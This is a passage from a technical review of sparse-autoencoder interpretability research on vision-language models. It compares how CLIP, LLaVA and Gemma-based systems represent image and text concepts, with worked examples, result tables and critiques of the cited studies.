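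Suppose the projections onto one direction average 0.10 for images and 0.15 for captions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both, and a projection must exceed 0.30 for the feature to be among the highest values and activate. The best cut-off on the projection would identify the modality only 69% of the time. But 0.30 is four standard deviations above the image average and only three above the caption average. If the projections are normally distributed, 0.003% of images and 0.135% of captions exceed it, so captions account for about 98% of the feature's activations.

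### Links between image features and text features

If an image feature and a text feature both represent giraffes, they should be active on the same image-caption pairs and point in similar directions. The bridge score that Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced multiplies these two properties:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\right]\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' directions, and the average is over true pairs. If both features have the value 1 on the same 2% of pairs and the cosine of their directions is 0.5, the score is 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01. Two features that are always active together but have perpendicular directions score zero. In this respect the bridge score is stricter than a correlation, which ignores direction.

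Adding up the scores of all feature pairs shows what the measure represents. Without the SAE's offset,

$$\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i z_i^{\text{image}} d_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\sum_j z_j^{\text{text}} d_j\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{x}\cdot\hat{y}\right]$$

The values $B_{ij}$ sum to the average similarity between an image's reconstructed vector and its caption's reconstructed vector, so each one is the contribution of a single feature pair.

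The image and text features linked by the highest scores had related meanings and often formed clusters, with several image features linked to several text features. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that unimodal features work together to connect the modalities, and their examples make this plausible. However, the score uses only true pairs, so an image feature active on every photograph and a text feature active on every caption could have a high bridge score. These features would not help CLIP match images with captions, because they would contribute as much to false pairs as to true ones.

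### The Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that the information common to both modalities is in features that images and text share, and that ordinary SAEs fail to find many of them. Their Iso-Energy assumption is that a feature for a shared concept should have the same average squared activation, or energy, in both modalities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}\left[z_k^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}\left[z_k^2\right]$$

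Their modality score also uses squared activations where Papadimitriou and colleagues use plain ones, which moves scores towards the extremes. A feature that is active equally often on images and text, but three times as strongly on text, scores 0.25 with plain activations and 0.10 with squared ones.

Dhimoïla and colleagues count a feature as bimodal if its score lies between 0.05 and 0.95. This generous range includes features with almost 19 times as much energy in one modality as in the other. They report that the exact cut-off makes little difference because most scores are close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

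The Aligned SAE adds a reward for agreement to the ordinary training loss. For a batch of *b* image-caption pairs, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \frac{\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \cos\left(z_i^{\text{image}},\, z_i^{\text{text}}\right)$$

where β sets the strength of the alignment penalty. The underlying SAE uses Matching Pursuit instead of TopK. It picks the feature that best fits the vector, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains until it has used a fixed number of features.

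The penalty is stricter than the Iso-Energy assumption in one way and looser in another. Iso-Energy concerns averages, so a feature could satisfy it by being active on giraffes in photographs and on trains in captions. The penalty rules this out by comparing the codes of matching images and captions. It is looser because cosine similarity ignores size. If every value in a caption's code were half the corresponding value in the image's code, the cosine would be 1, but the text energy would be a quarter of the image energy.

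β also has to be in a narrow range. On CLIP, values below $10^{-4}$ had almost no effect, while values above $10^{-3}$ produced features that were active on every input. Such features raise the cosine similarity without representing anything, and Dhimoïla and colleagues settled on about $10^{-4}$.

### A test with known features

Artificial data can show whether the penalty recovers shared features or creates false ones. Dhimoïla and colleagues generated vectors from known directions, with similarities between pairs that resembled CLIP's. In one dataset, a shared concept had practically the same direction in both modalities. In the other, its image and text directions clearly differed, so the correct result was two unimodal features.

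| Image and text directions | SAE | Distance from the true directions | Agreement with the true activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practically the same | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Practically the same | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

The penalty helped a lot when the concepts were shared and did almost no harm when they weren't. All the SAEs, including the one that learned the wrong features, explained at least 99% of the variance.

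The Aligned SAE is still far from solving the first case, since its activations agree with the true ones at only 0.52. The test also covers only two settings, and real concepts may fall between them, with similar but not identical directions.

### Results on six vision-language models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained ordinary and aligned SAEs on a million Laion vectors from each of six VLMs, including two from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The SAEs represented each input with 20 features. They measured functional alignment, ρ, as the total bridge score of feature pairs with at least one bimodal feature, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal features. They also removed all unimodal features from the reconstructed vectors and measured how much recall fell, where recall is the share of images and captions whose true partner ranks first among 256 candidates.

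In each cell, the ordinary SAE comes first and the aligned one second:

| VLM | Variance explained | ρ | Increase in ρ | Recall lost without unimodal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.327 → 4.232 | 12.9 times | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP, large | 0.793 → 0.787 | 1.566 → 4.086 | 2.6 times | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP, base | 0.754 → 0.742 | 4.072 → 16.02 | 3.9 times | 0.037 → 0.018 |
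| OpenCLIP, large | 0.755 → 0.747 | 8.737 → 16.58 | 1.9 times | 0.001 → 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 1.370 → 2.182 | 1.6 times | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.713 → 1.475 | 2.1 times | 0.007 → −0.006 |

ρ rose more than tenfold only in the base CLIP. In the other five models, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. The paper nevertheless describes the increase as more than tenfold across models.

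Bimodal features also do not carry the entire alignment signal. In the base CLIP, ρ is 4.232, so they account for about 81% of the total bridge score, compared with only 60% in SigLIP2. Even these shares include links between a bimodal feature and a unimodal one. Removing the unimodal features from the base CLIP lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points.

The SigLIP2 results show why the removal test is more informative than ρ. Pairs of unimodal features account for 40% of the model's total bridge score, but removing them doesn't lower recall. They may add nearly the same amount of similarity to matching and mismatched image-caption pairs, which would raise the average similarity without helping to distinguish the right caption from the wrong ones. However, the test is weaker for SigLIP2 than for the other models, because the original model found the right partner for only 36% of Laion items,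 compared with 81% on COCO.

The last column supports Dhimoïla and colleagues more than the main result about ρ does. In five of the six VLMs, removing unimodal features from an ordinary SAE lowers matching performance by less than four percentage points, so most of what those models need for matching is in bimodal features even without the added penalty.

### What the unimodal features contain

The few unimodal features with the most energy behave like constants. In the base CLIP, the most energetic text-only features have an average pairwise cosine similarity of about 0.96 and are never active on the same input. Together they cover 46% of all inputs. Since half the inputs are texts, nearly every text activates exactly one of them. Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret these features as slight variations on a single direction that marks a vector as text.

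Other unimodal features represent things that occur in only one modality. Some image features respond to badly cropped pictures, and some text features respond to lists of names. It makes sense for an SAE to learn separate features for these, since captions rarely describe how a photograph was cropped.

Removing all unimodal features brings the image and text vectors together, while shifting the two averages to the same point leaves the groups clearly distinguishable. The gap should shrink when everything specific to a modality is removed, so the more informative result is that matching gets only slightly worse in most of the VLMs. This suggests that the image-specific and text-specific components are approximately perpendicular to each other and to the shared components. They would then add little to the dot product of an image and a caption, so removing them would barely change the ranking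 by dot product.

The same idea improves vector arithmetic. To find a blue version of a red gemstone, one can add the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the image vector of a ruby, but this also adds whatever marks the description as text. Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the description's bimodal features, then tested how accurately a classifier could tell the results from real image vectors. A score of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable. On a collection of fashion photographs, the score fell from 0.86–0.99 to 0.61–0.77, so the results were closer to real image vectors but still recognisably different. The figure for the base CLIP is uncertain because it is 0.77 in one of the paper's tables and 0.63 in another.

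### One concept with two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question whether a shared concept has the same direction for images and text, as both sides of this argument tend to assume. They trained one SAE on image vectors and another on text vectors from the same VLM, then correlated the features across COCO image-caption pairs. More strongly correlated features had more similar directions, but even features with correlations above 0.8 typically had clearly different directions. For example, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58. The pattern held in four VLMs and in larger versions of them.

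Some of this distance could come from the SAEs, because directions also vary between SAEs trained on the same vectors. Training two SAEs on the image vectors alone would show how large this effect is. Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies different directions for at least one concept, but the proof assumes that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts. Real captions leave out some of what is in the image, which would lower the similarity between image and caption vectors even if every shared concept had a single direction.

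A two-dimensional example shows how one SAE can split such a concept. Suppose giraffe photographs have the vector (0.87, 0.5) and giraffe captions have (0.87, −0.5). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Here are three possible dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Photograph | Caption | Features per input | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 × (0.87, 0.5) | 1 × (0.87, −0.5) | 1 | 0 |
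| Merged | 0.87 × (1, 0) | 0.87 × (1, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Shared plus remainder | 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) | 0.87 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, −1) | 2 | 0 |

If each input may use only one feature, the split dictionary does better because it reconstructs both vectors exactly. Lee and colleagues prove that this holds in general when concepts are rare and the SAE has at least two features per concept. With fewer features, the SAE has to merge directions that are close together, whether or not they represent the same concept.

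The penalty can reverse the choice, favouring the merged dictionary despite its worse reconstruction. The merged dictionary has a total error of 0.5 over the two inputs, but its codes have a cosine similarity of 1. The split dictionary has no error and a similarity of 0. With the penalty used by Dhimoïla and colleagues, merging therefore gives the lower loss once β exceeds 0.5. Lee and colleagues analysed a version that multiplies the raw code values instead. This reduces the reward for merging to 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75, and raises the threshold to about 0.67.

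This trade-off disappears if an input may use two features. The third dictionary reconstructs both vectors exactly, and its codes, (0.87, 0.5, 0) for the photograph and (0.87, 0, 0.5) for the caption, have a cosine similarity of 0.75. For any positive β, the third dictionary is better than the split dictionary. The proofs by Lee and colleagues exclude this option because they allow only one active feature per input.

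### Linked pairs or bimodal features?

The split dictionary fits the account of Papadimitriou and colleagues, in which the photograph and caption activate different features and a bridge connects them. The third dictionary fits the account of Dhimoïla and colleagues, with one bimodal feature and two unimodal features that mark the modality. Both dictionaries reconstruct the same vectors, whose similarity is 0.5. In the split dictionary, the unimodal pair contributes all of this similarity. In the third, the bimodal feature contributes 0.75 and the unimodal pair contributes −0.25.

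The vectors alone therefore can't settle the dispute, and the answer depends partly on which description uses fewer active features. Suppose a photograph contains ten concepts. The split dictionary needs ten active features. The third dictionary needs eleven if all ten concepts differ between images and text in the same way, because a single image-only feature can supply the remainder for all of them. If every concept has its own remainder, it needs twenty. With a limit of 20 features per input, bimodal features would fit easily in the first case, while the second would strongly favour splitting.

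There is evidence for both. The base CLIP's text features that are nearly parallel and constantly used suggest that a large part of the mismatch is common to all features. But Lee and colleagues gave each modality its own SAE, whose offset can absorb a constant difference, and the directions still didn't match. To measure how much of the mismatch is common, one could average the difference between matched image and text directions, subtract that average from each pair's difference, and measure the distances again.

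For most practical purposes, the removal test is a better guide than the number of unimodal features. If linked pairs carried the information needed for matching, removing them should ruin recall. Removing them seriously reduces recall only in the base CLIP, so the account based on links fits that model best. Papadimitriou and colleagues are right that most active features in an ordinary SAE appear unimodal, but this describes the SAE's dictionary and is weak evidence that the VLM itself represents image and text concepts separately.

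### Results that depend on the SAE and the penalty

The most dramatic result, from the base CLIP, is also sensitive to the type of SAE. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared six types at two sizes. The smaller SAEs had 8 features for every dimension of the joint space, with about 20 active per input. The larger ones had 64 features per dimension, with about 50 active. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activate any feature whose value is high enough, with no fixed limit on how many are active.

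| SAE type | ρ, smaller | Recall lost, smaller | ρ, larger | Recall lost, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 0.134 | 1.71 | −0.024 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 0.06 | 1.41 | 0.028 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 0.05 | 1.77 | 0.024 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 0.05 | 2.71 | 0.089 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.33 | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Matching Pursuit with alignment penalty | 4.23 | 0.12 | 2.69 | 0.052 |

The 13-fold increase starts from the lowest ρ of any type. The Aligned SAE has only about twice the ρ of an ordinary TopK SAE and loses more than twice as much recall. Among the larger SAEs, BatchTopK reaches nearly the same ρ without any penalty.

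This may be partly because Matching Pursuit can learn near-duplicates of a feature, while the other types discourage directions that are very close together. The penalty may therefore mainly correct a weakness of Matching Pursuit. At the smaller size, the TopK SAE explains less variance than the Aligned SAE (0.78 compared with 0.84), so its reconstructed vectors may have had less recall to lose.

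Lee and colleagues tested the penalty in a different setting. They trained TopK SAEs on the base CLIP with about 2.8 million image-caption pairs, then used the sparse codes themselves to match COCO images with captions. They included a group-sparse penalty from Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, which for each feature adds

$$\sqrt{(z^{\text{image}})^2 + (z^{\text{text}})^2}$$

to the loss. In the giraffe example, this comes to 1 + 1 = 2 for the split dictionary and $\sqrt{0.75 + 0.75}$ ≈ 1.22 for the merged one, so sharing a feature is cheaper. If the penalty's weight rises above 1.22, however, the loss is lowest when no feature is active at all.

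The paper's own method needs no penalty. It trains a separate SAE for each modality, each with half as many features, then pairs the features one to one by correlation and renumbers them to match.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption first | Correct image first | ImageNet accuracy from class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| With alignment penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
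| With group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, renumbered | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The last two rows use the same features, so the whole improvement comes from numbering them consistently. InterVenchA lacks this renumbered baseline.

The alignment penalty didn't help in this experiment, though its scores varied considerably between runs (4.7% with a spread of 1.9 points). Reconstruction was only slightly worse, so the trade-off that the theory predicts was small at this penalty strength. These results don't contradict those of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who combined the penalty with Matching Pursuit rather than TopK. The renumbered SAEs also had an advantage because their pairing directly maximises the correlation between image and text features, which is close to what retrieval by code requires.

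On artificial data, Lee and colleagues found that one SAE for both modalities recovered image and text directions better than two separate SAEs when the directions were identical. When the directions were close but different, the single SAE often merged them, and separate SAEs did better. At a cosine distance of 0.5, which Lee and colleagues chose to resemble real VLMs, a stronger alignment penalty improved agreement between the codes but made the recovered directions less accurate. However, every concept in this data was given its own difference between modalities, so the results can't show whether this is true of real VLMs, which is the most important question in the dispute.

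### Penalties on image regions

A penalty can also affect both modalities without comparing them. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained SAEs on the vectors of image patches and text tokens at several layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that generates text. Their results therefore concern a language model's internal representations rather than a joint space like CLIP's.

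Their structured SAE first groups the patches of an image into regions, using how strongly patches attend to one another and how close together they are. It then adds two penalties. If $s_j^g$ is the overall activity of feature *j* in region *g*, with *N* features and *G* regions, they are

$$L_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j\Big(\sum_g s_j^g\Big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g$$

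The first penalty discourages a feature from being active in several regions. Ignoring the factor 1/*N*, a feature with an activity of 1 in each of two regions adds (1 + 1)² = 4 to the penalty, while two features that each have an activity of 1 in a single region add 1 + 1 = 2. The second penalty encourages each region to use few features.

At layer 15, the overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still explained over 99% of the variance. Part of this improvement is expected, because the regions used for scoring come from the same grouping procedure as those used in training.

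The penalties apply only to image patches, so their effect on text is more interesting. Language models described what activated each feature in images and in text, then judged whether the two descriptions agreed. At layer 5, the proportion of features with consistent descriptions rose by 4.3%. Cleaner image features thus seem to make the shared features slightly more consistent. However, the example images were selected in a way that favoured those where a feature matched a region, which could also make the image descriptions cleaner.

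The first penalty could even favor splitting some concepts across features. In a photograph of two giraffes standing apart, a single giraffe feature that responds to both incurs a larger penalty than two features that respond to one each.

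## Passing image features into a language model

Qwen2.5-VL belongs to a family of VLMs that write text about an image instead of comparing it with a caption. LLaVA is a simpler member of the family. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into one vector $v_i$ per patch, and a small trained network, the projector, converts each of these into a vector of the kind that the language model uses for words. In the simplest version, the projector is a linear map:

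$$e_i = P v_i + c$$

The language model receives these image tokens together with the user's question. It processes both with the same layers, then generates its answer one token at a time.

Images and words pass through the same layers, so one SAE can encode both. Researchers can also change a feature and observe how the model's answer changes, an effect that correlations alone can't establish. InterVenchA and the removal of unimodal features in CLIP also change features, but they measure the effect on a classifier or on retrieval rather than on generated text.

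### Measuring whether an image feature has one meaning

To interpret such a change, a researcher must know what the feature represents. Pach and colleagues designed their monosemanticity score to measure how far a feature responds to one kind of thing. They rescale its activations so that the lowest value over a set of images is 0 and the highest is 1. With $a_n$ as the rescaled value for image *n* and $s_{nm}$ as the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m* according to DINOv2, the score is

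$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

Suppose a feature has rescaled values of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots and 0.1 on a ruler. The similarity is 0.9 between the parrots, 0.2 between the first parrot and the ruler, and 0.1 between the second parrot and the ruler. Multiplying the values in each pair gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.748 / 0.98, or about 0.76. The unweighted average similarity is 0.40.

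Pach and colleagues checked the score with 1,000 questions, each answered by three people. The 82.8% agreement reported earlier is an average over small and large score differences. When two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, people agreed with the ranking only 56.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agreement reached 100% when the difference was between 0.8 and 0.9.

The formula favours sparse features. An ordinary neuron has some value on every image, and rescaling can give an average image a value near one half. Nearly every pair of images then contributes to the score, which pulls it towards the similarity of two random images even if the neuron's top images are all parrots. This may explain why the best original neurons in CLIP scored only 0.01, while the best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 1.00.

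Scoring with DINOv2 could also give low scores to features that have a clear meaning, such as the ones Cornet and colleagues linked to captions. The images for their feature for things people ride, for example, look very different from one another. The score would therefore be a poor way to decide which CLIP features to compare with text.

### Changing one image feature in LLaVA

Pach and colleagues intervened on LLaVA by training an SAE on patch vectors from layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder and inserting it between the encoder and the projector. They set one feature to a fixed value and decoded the result into patch vectors, leaving the projector and language model unchanged.

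In one example, they gave LLaVA a white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a pencil feature, the poem first mentioned attributes of pencils and eventually became about pencils. Lowering the values of the features for knives and laptops made LLaVA leave those objects out of its descriptions, but it still mentioned the strawberries and the pencil holder beside them.

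They also tested 100 features with a language model as the judge. They tested insertion with ten prompts, such as a request to invent a new holiday, and suppression by asking LLaVA to describe images. They compared the SAE with difference-in-means, a standard method that takes the difference between the average vectors of two groups of inputs as the direction to add or remove.

| | SAE feature | Difference-in-means |
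|---|---|---|
| Insertion: concept appears | 48.7% | 53.1% |
| Insertion: answer still follows the prompt | 85.8% | 66.2% |
| Insertion: both | 42.4% | 35.8% |
| Suppression: concept disappears | 64.4% | 64.0% |
| Suppression: unrelated content remains | 81.4% | 38.7% |
| Suppression: both | 52.5% | 33.3% |

The SAE features are no better at inserting or removing a concept, but they change the rest of the answer less. Insertion still fails more than half the time.

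In another test, Pach and colleagues had LLaVA describe a white image in one word while they set one feature at a time to 100. They used CLIP to compare the word with the 16 images that activate the feature most. The similarity averaged 0.259 with the intervention and 0.212 without it. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the increase from the intervention is almost half of the difference between random and correct pairs.

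These experiments show that LLaVA's language model can respond to the direction of an image feature. They are weaker evidence that the model relies on the feature for ordinary photographs, because the interventions can push activations far outside their normal range. Suppression used negative values, which SAE features do not normally take. Setting the feature to zero would better test what it contributes to an ordinary answer.

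Pach and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no clear effect on the answer. Others have an effect broader than their meaning. For example, a feature for golden retrievers can make LLaVA write about dogs of any kind. Pach and colleagues suggest that the language model may lack the encoder's fine distinctions, or that the two may not be perfectly aligned.

### Comparing a question with a picture

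A more direct way to look for shared features is to train an SAE inside the language model and give the model the same concept as text and as an image. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this with the middle layers of LLaVA 1.5 in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*. They first asked a question such as "What is a clock?" without an image and recorded the active features. They then showed LLaVA a picture of a clock, asked for a description without naming the object, and recorded the features active in its response.

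The most active features overlapped for nearly all the classes they examined. Olson and colleagues call this a qualitative observation that needs further validation.

The main problem is that they read the image-side features after LLaVA has written that the picture shows a clock. By then, its activations contain the word "clock", so a purely textual feature would be active in both conditions. The overlap therefore shows that LLaVA uses similar features when it writes about clocks in two situations. Testing whether the picture itself activates these features would require reading them at the image tokens, before the model writes anything.

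A baseline is also missing. Some features may be active in any description, so the clock question's overlap with the clock picture should be compared with its overlap with a picture of a giraffe.

In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues examined image tokens using one SAE on the projector's output and another at layer 6 of the language model. The same main regions activated features at both points, and additional patches became active at layer 6. This suggests that the language model keeps visual information through its early layers, but not that it represents this information with the features it uses for words.

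### Reading image tokens with a dictionary trained on text

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to the language model Gemma-2-2B and trained only a linear projector, first on 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 instructions with answers. Because the language model's weights never changed, they could apply SAEs that other researchers had already trained on Gemma's text activations, without training a new SAE or reading the model's answer. Any text feature that responds to a picture in this system therefore existed before the model received its first image.

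They measured three things at the image tokens in each of Gemma's 26 layers:

- **Reconstruction error.** This is the text SAE's squared error on the image tokens.
- **Sparsity.** This is the fraction of text features that are active. An SAE that receives unfamiliar vectors may activate far more features than it does for text.
- **Matching descriptions.** GPT-4o received the descriptions of the three most active features and judged whether any of them strongly matched something in the image. Venhoff and colleagues first removed features that are active on a large share of inputs.

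As a reference, Venhoff and colleagues wrote the visual information from each example as text and ran it through Gemma. All three measures converged around layer 18. They conclude that image representations are fully mapped onto text features at that layer and misaligned in earlier layers.

The early mismatch is harder to interpret than the late match. The reconstruction error is not divided by the length of the vector, so an image token three times as long as a text token would have nine times the squared error at the same relative accuracy. A text SAE may also fail on an early image token that already carries the right concept but also has a large component that text tokens never have. The low rate of matching descriptions makes it unlikely that scale alone explains the mismatch, although that measure uses only the three strongest features.

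Other results also point to late alignment. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on both the image and text activations of LLaVA-NeXT, a later version of LLaVA. It found that image and text representations are largely separate but become increasingly shared in deeper layers. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took SAEs trained on a language model and trained them further on the multimodal version. Training on image tokens rotated the features of early layers more than training on text tokens did.

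However, *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that some image tokens are close to text as soon as they enter the language model. It sorts image tokens into "sink", "dead" and "alive" groups. Sink and dead tokens are nearly the same for every picture, and dead tokens also have almost no influence on the model. Alive tokens carry the image's content and lie near the centre of the text vectors. Venhoff and colleagues averaged their error over all image tokens, which could hide an early match in the alive ones. But a token could lie near the centre of all text vectors without activating the text feature for the object it shows.

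### Late alignment is not universal

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated these measurements with three language models and three image encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 and I-JEPA, a vision-only encoder that learns by predicting the representations of hidden image regions. In two sizes of Gemma 2, image tokens again came to resemble text only in late layers. They never did in LLaMA-3.1-8B, where the reconstruction error stayed high throughout the network and the feature descriptions seldom matched the picture.

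LLaMA could still use the images. With DINOv2 as the encoder, it answered 41.0% of the questions correctly in GQA, a test of reasoning about pictures, compared with 43.5% for the smaller Gemma. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, both were correct 76.6% of the time. A language model can therefore answer questions about a picture even if a text SAE detects no familiar features at the image tokens. The lack of familiar features could be due to how LLaMA represents images or to its SAEs, which came from a different collection from Gemma's.

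Kravets and colleagues then trained the projector to produce vectors that the text SAEs can reconstruct. Their method, VISTA, adds the reconstruction error at a set of layers *M* to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \text{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert^2$$

where $e^l$ is the vector of an image token at layer *l*. They used the first five layers. Image tokens then resembled text from the first layer in all the language models, and for DINOv2 with the smaller Gemma, the rate of matching descriptions roughly tripled on average. LLaMA's scores with DINOv2 rose to 51.6% on GQA and 84.2% on POPE, while the smaller Gemma lost 1.4 points on GQA and 0.3 on POPE. Alignment with text features can evidently help a language model use images, even though it isn't necessary.

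### Editing one object in a picture

If an image token represents a cat with the text feature for cats, subtracting that feature's direction should remove the cat from the model's answer. Kravets and colleagues tested this on 100 COCO images. They changed only the tokens inside the object's bounding box, and only in Gemma's first three layers. To replace the object, they added the direction of a different object. A language model gave each answer 2 points for a successful edit, 1 for a successful edit with invented details, and 0 for a failure.

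| Features edited | Encoder | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features, VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Text features, VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Text features, VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Text features, ordinary projector | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Text features, ordinary projector | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Text features, ordinary projector | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Image features, whole picture | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
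| Image features, selected patches | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

The last two rows use the SAE method of Pach and colleagues and an adapted version of the SAE from Lim and colleagues. Kravets and colleagues report improvements of 35% and 47% over the best of these baselines. But the systems compared differ in both encoder (DINOv2 versus CLIP) and features (text versus image). With CLIP, VISTA does worse than both baselines and even an ordinary projector. An SAE trained on DINOv2 patches would be a fairer baseline.

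DINOv2 probably has the advantage because it more often stores information about an object in the patches that show it. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activates a text feature lies within the bounding box of the matching object. With the smaller Gemma, it did so 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, 70.2% for I-JEPA and 20.1% for CLIP. If the boxes cover about a fifth of the picture on average, CLIP's result is no better than choosing a patch at random. With CLIP, the cat feature may be active on a patch of background, so editing the cat's patches has little effect. An encoder trained without captions can therefore be easier to connect to text features patch by patch than one trained with captions.

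The poor results with an ordinary projector are consistent with late alignment, since the edits were made in the first three layers. Text directions could still work near layer 18, where Gemma's image tokens resemble text without any extra loss.

Even the best version often changes more than the target. In 49 of its 96 successful removals, the model added invented details. In one example, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there instead.

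### Counting features that respond to both

These tests don't measure how many features a language model shares between pictures and words. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, examined the first 5,000 of 131,072 features from an SAE at layer 24 of LLaVA-NeXT. For each feature, they took the five examples with the highest average activation on image tokens and the five with the highest on text tokens. A larger VLM then tried to describe what each set had in common. They counted a feature as multimodal if the VLM produced a description for both sets and if CLIP and ALIGN, a similar model, each gave the two descriptions a similarity score of at least 0.8.

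They found 2,291 textual features, 470 visual ones and 132 multimodal ones, such as a feature for breakfast food. The other 2,107 had no usable description. By this count, fewer than 5% of the described features are multimodal, but that share depends heavily on the threshold. Only 249 features had a description for both modalities, and 223 of them count as multimodal at a threshold of 0.7, compared with 23 at 0.9.

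The procedure could also make the count too high or too low. The VLM received the accompanying questions and answers when it described the images, and the images when it described the text, which could make the two descriptions more alike than the activations justify. But a feature that is active on both modalities counts as textual if the VLM can't describe the images that activate it.

Lanza and colleagues also set one feature of each type to 60, nearly 20 times the average activation, while LLaVA-NeXT wrote a story. The multimodal feature seemed to change the story most, especially when the prompt included an image. There was only one example per type, so the difference could reflect the particular features chosen. They also say their findings do not establish a causal relationship.

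### What the projector adds and loses

All these systems contain a projector trained on images paired with text. When a picture activates a text feature, this shows that the encoder, projector and language model together connect the picture to that feature, but not that the encoder already had the same feature.

For a linear projector, the algebra shows what can be inferred about the encoder. Let *w* be the direction along which a text feature reads the language model's input. Its response to a patch is

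$$w \cdot e_i = (P^{\top} w)\cdot v_i + w \cdot c$$

Apart from a constant, the text feature measures the encoder's vector along the direction $P^{\top}w$. If the feature responds to giraffes, the encoder's vector already contained information about giraffes along that direction. But training the projector set this direction, which need not match any single encoder feature. If DINOv2 represents elephants, zebras and giraffes with separate features, $P^{\top}w$ could be the sum of their directions.

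Even this limited inference fails at layer 18, because by then the language model's own nonlinear layers have combined information from many tokens.

A projector can also lose information. *SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connected DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna and kept both frozen. It used one sparse encoder for DINOv2's features before and after a learned nonlinear mapping towards text. Scores on object recognition tests fell from 66.6% before the mapping to 59.8% after it, and scores on spatial relation tests fell from 76.1% to 65.5%. If an image fails to activate a text feature, the concept may have been in the image encoder but become harder to read after the mapping.

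The choice of mapping also affects what the language model can write. With the nonlinear mapping, 72.3% of captions for pictures of surfing mentioned surfing, compared with 59.0% for a mapping that preserves the geometry of the encoder's vectors. The 59.0% figure is more interesting for comparing encoders, because a mapping that preserves geometry has much less freedom to create a correspondence that wasn't there.

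Withholding a concept from the projector's training would be a stronger test. One could remove every picture and caption of giraffes, train a linear projector on the rest, and check whether a photograph of a giraffe activates Gemma's existing giraffe feature. If it did, the encoder and the language model would have to place giraffes in corresponding positions relative to other concepts, because the projector was never trained to link them. Kravets and colleagues came closest to this when they tested VISTA on images from DomainNet, which covers several visual styles, and found a similar rate of matching descriptions. This tests whether the link holds across styles, but it doesn't test concepts missing from the projector's training.
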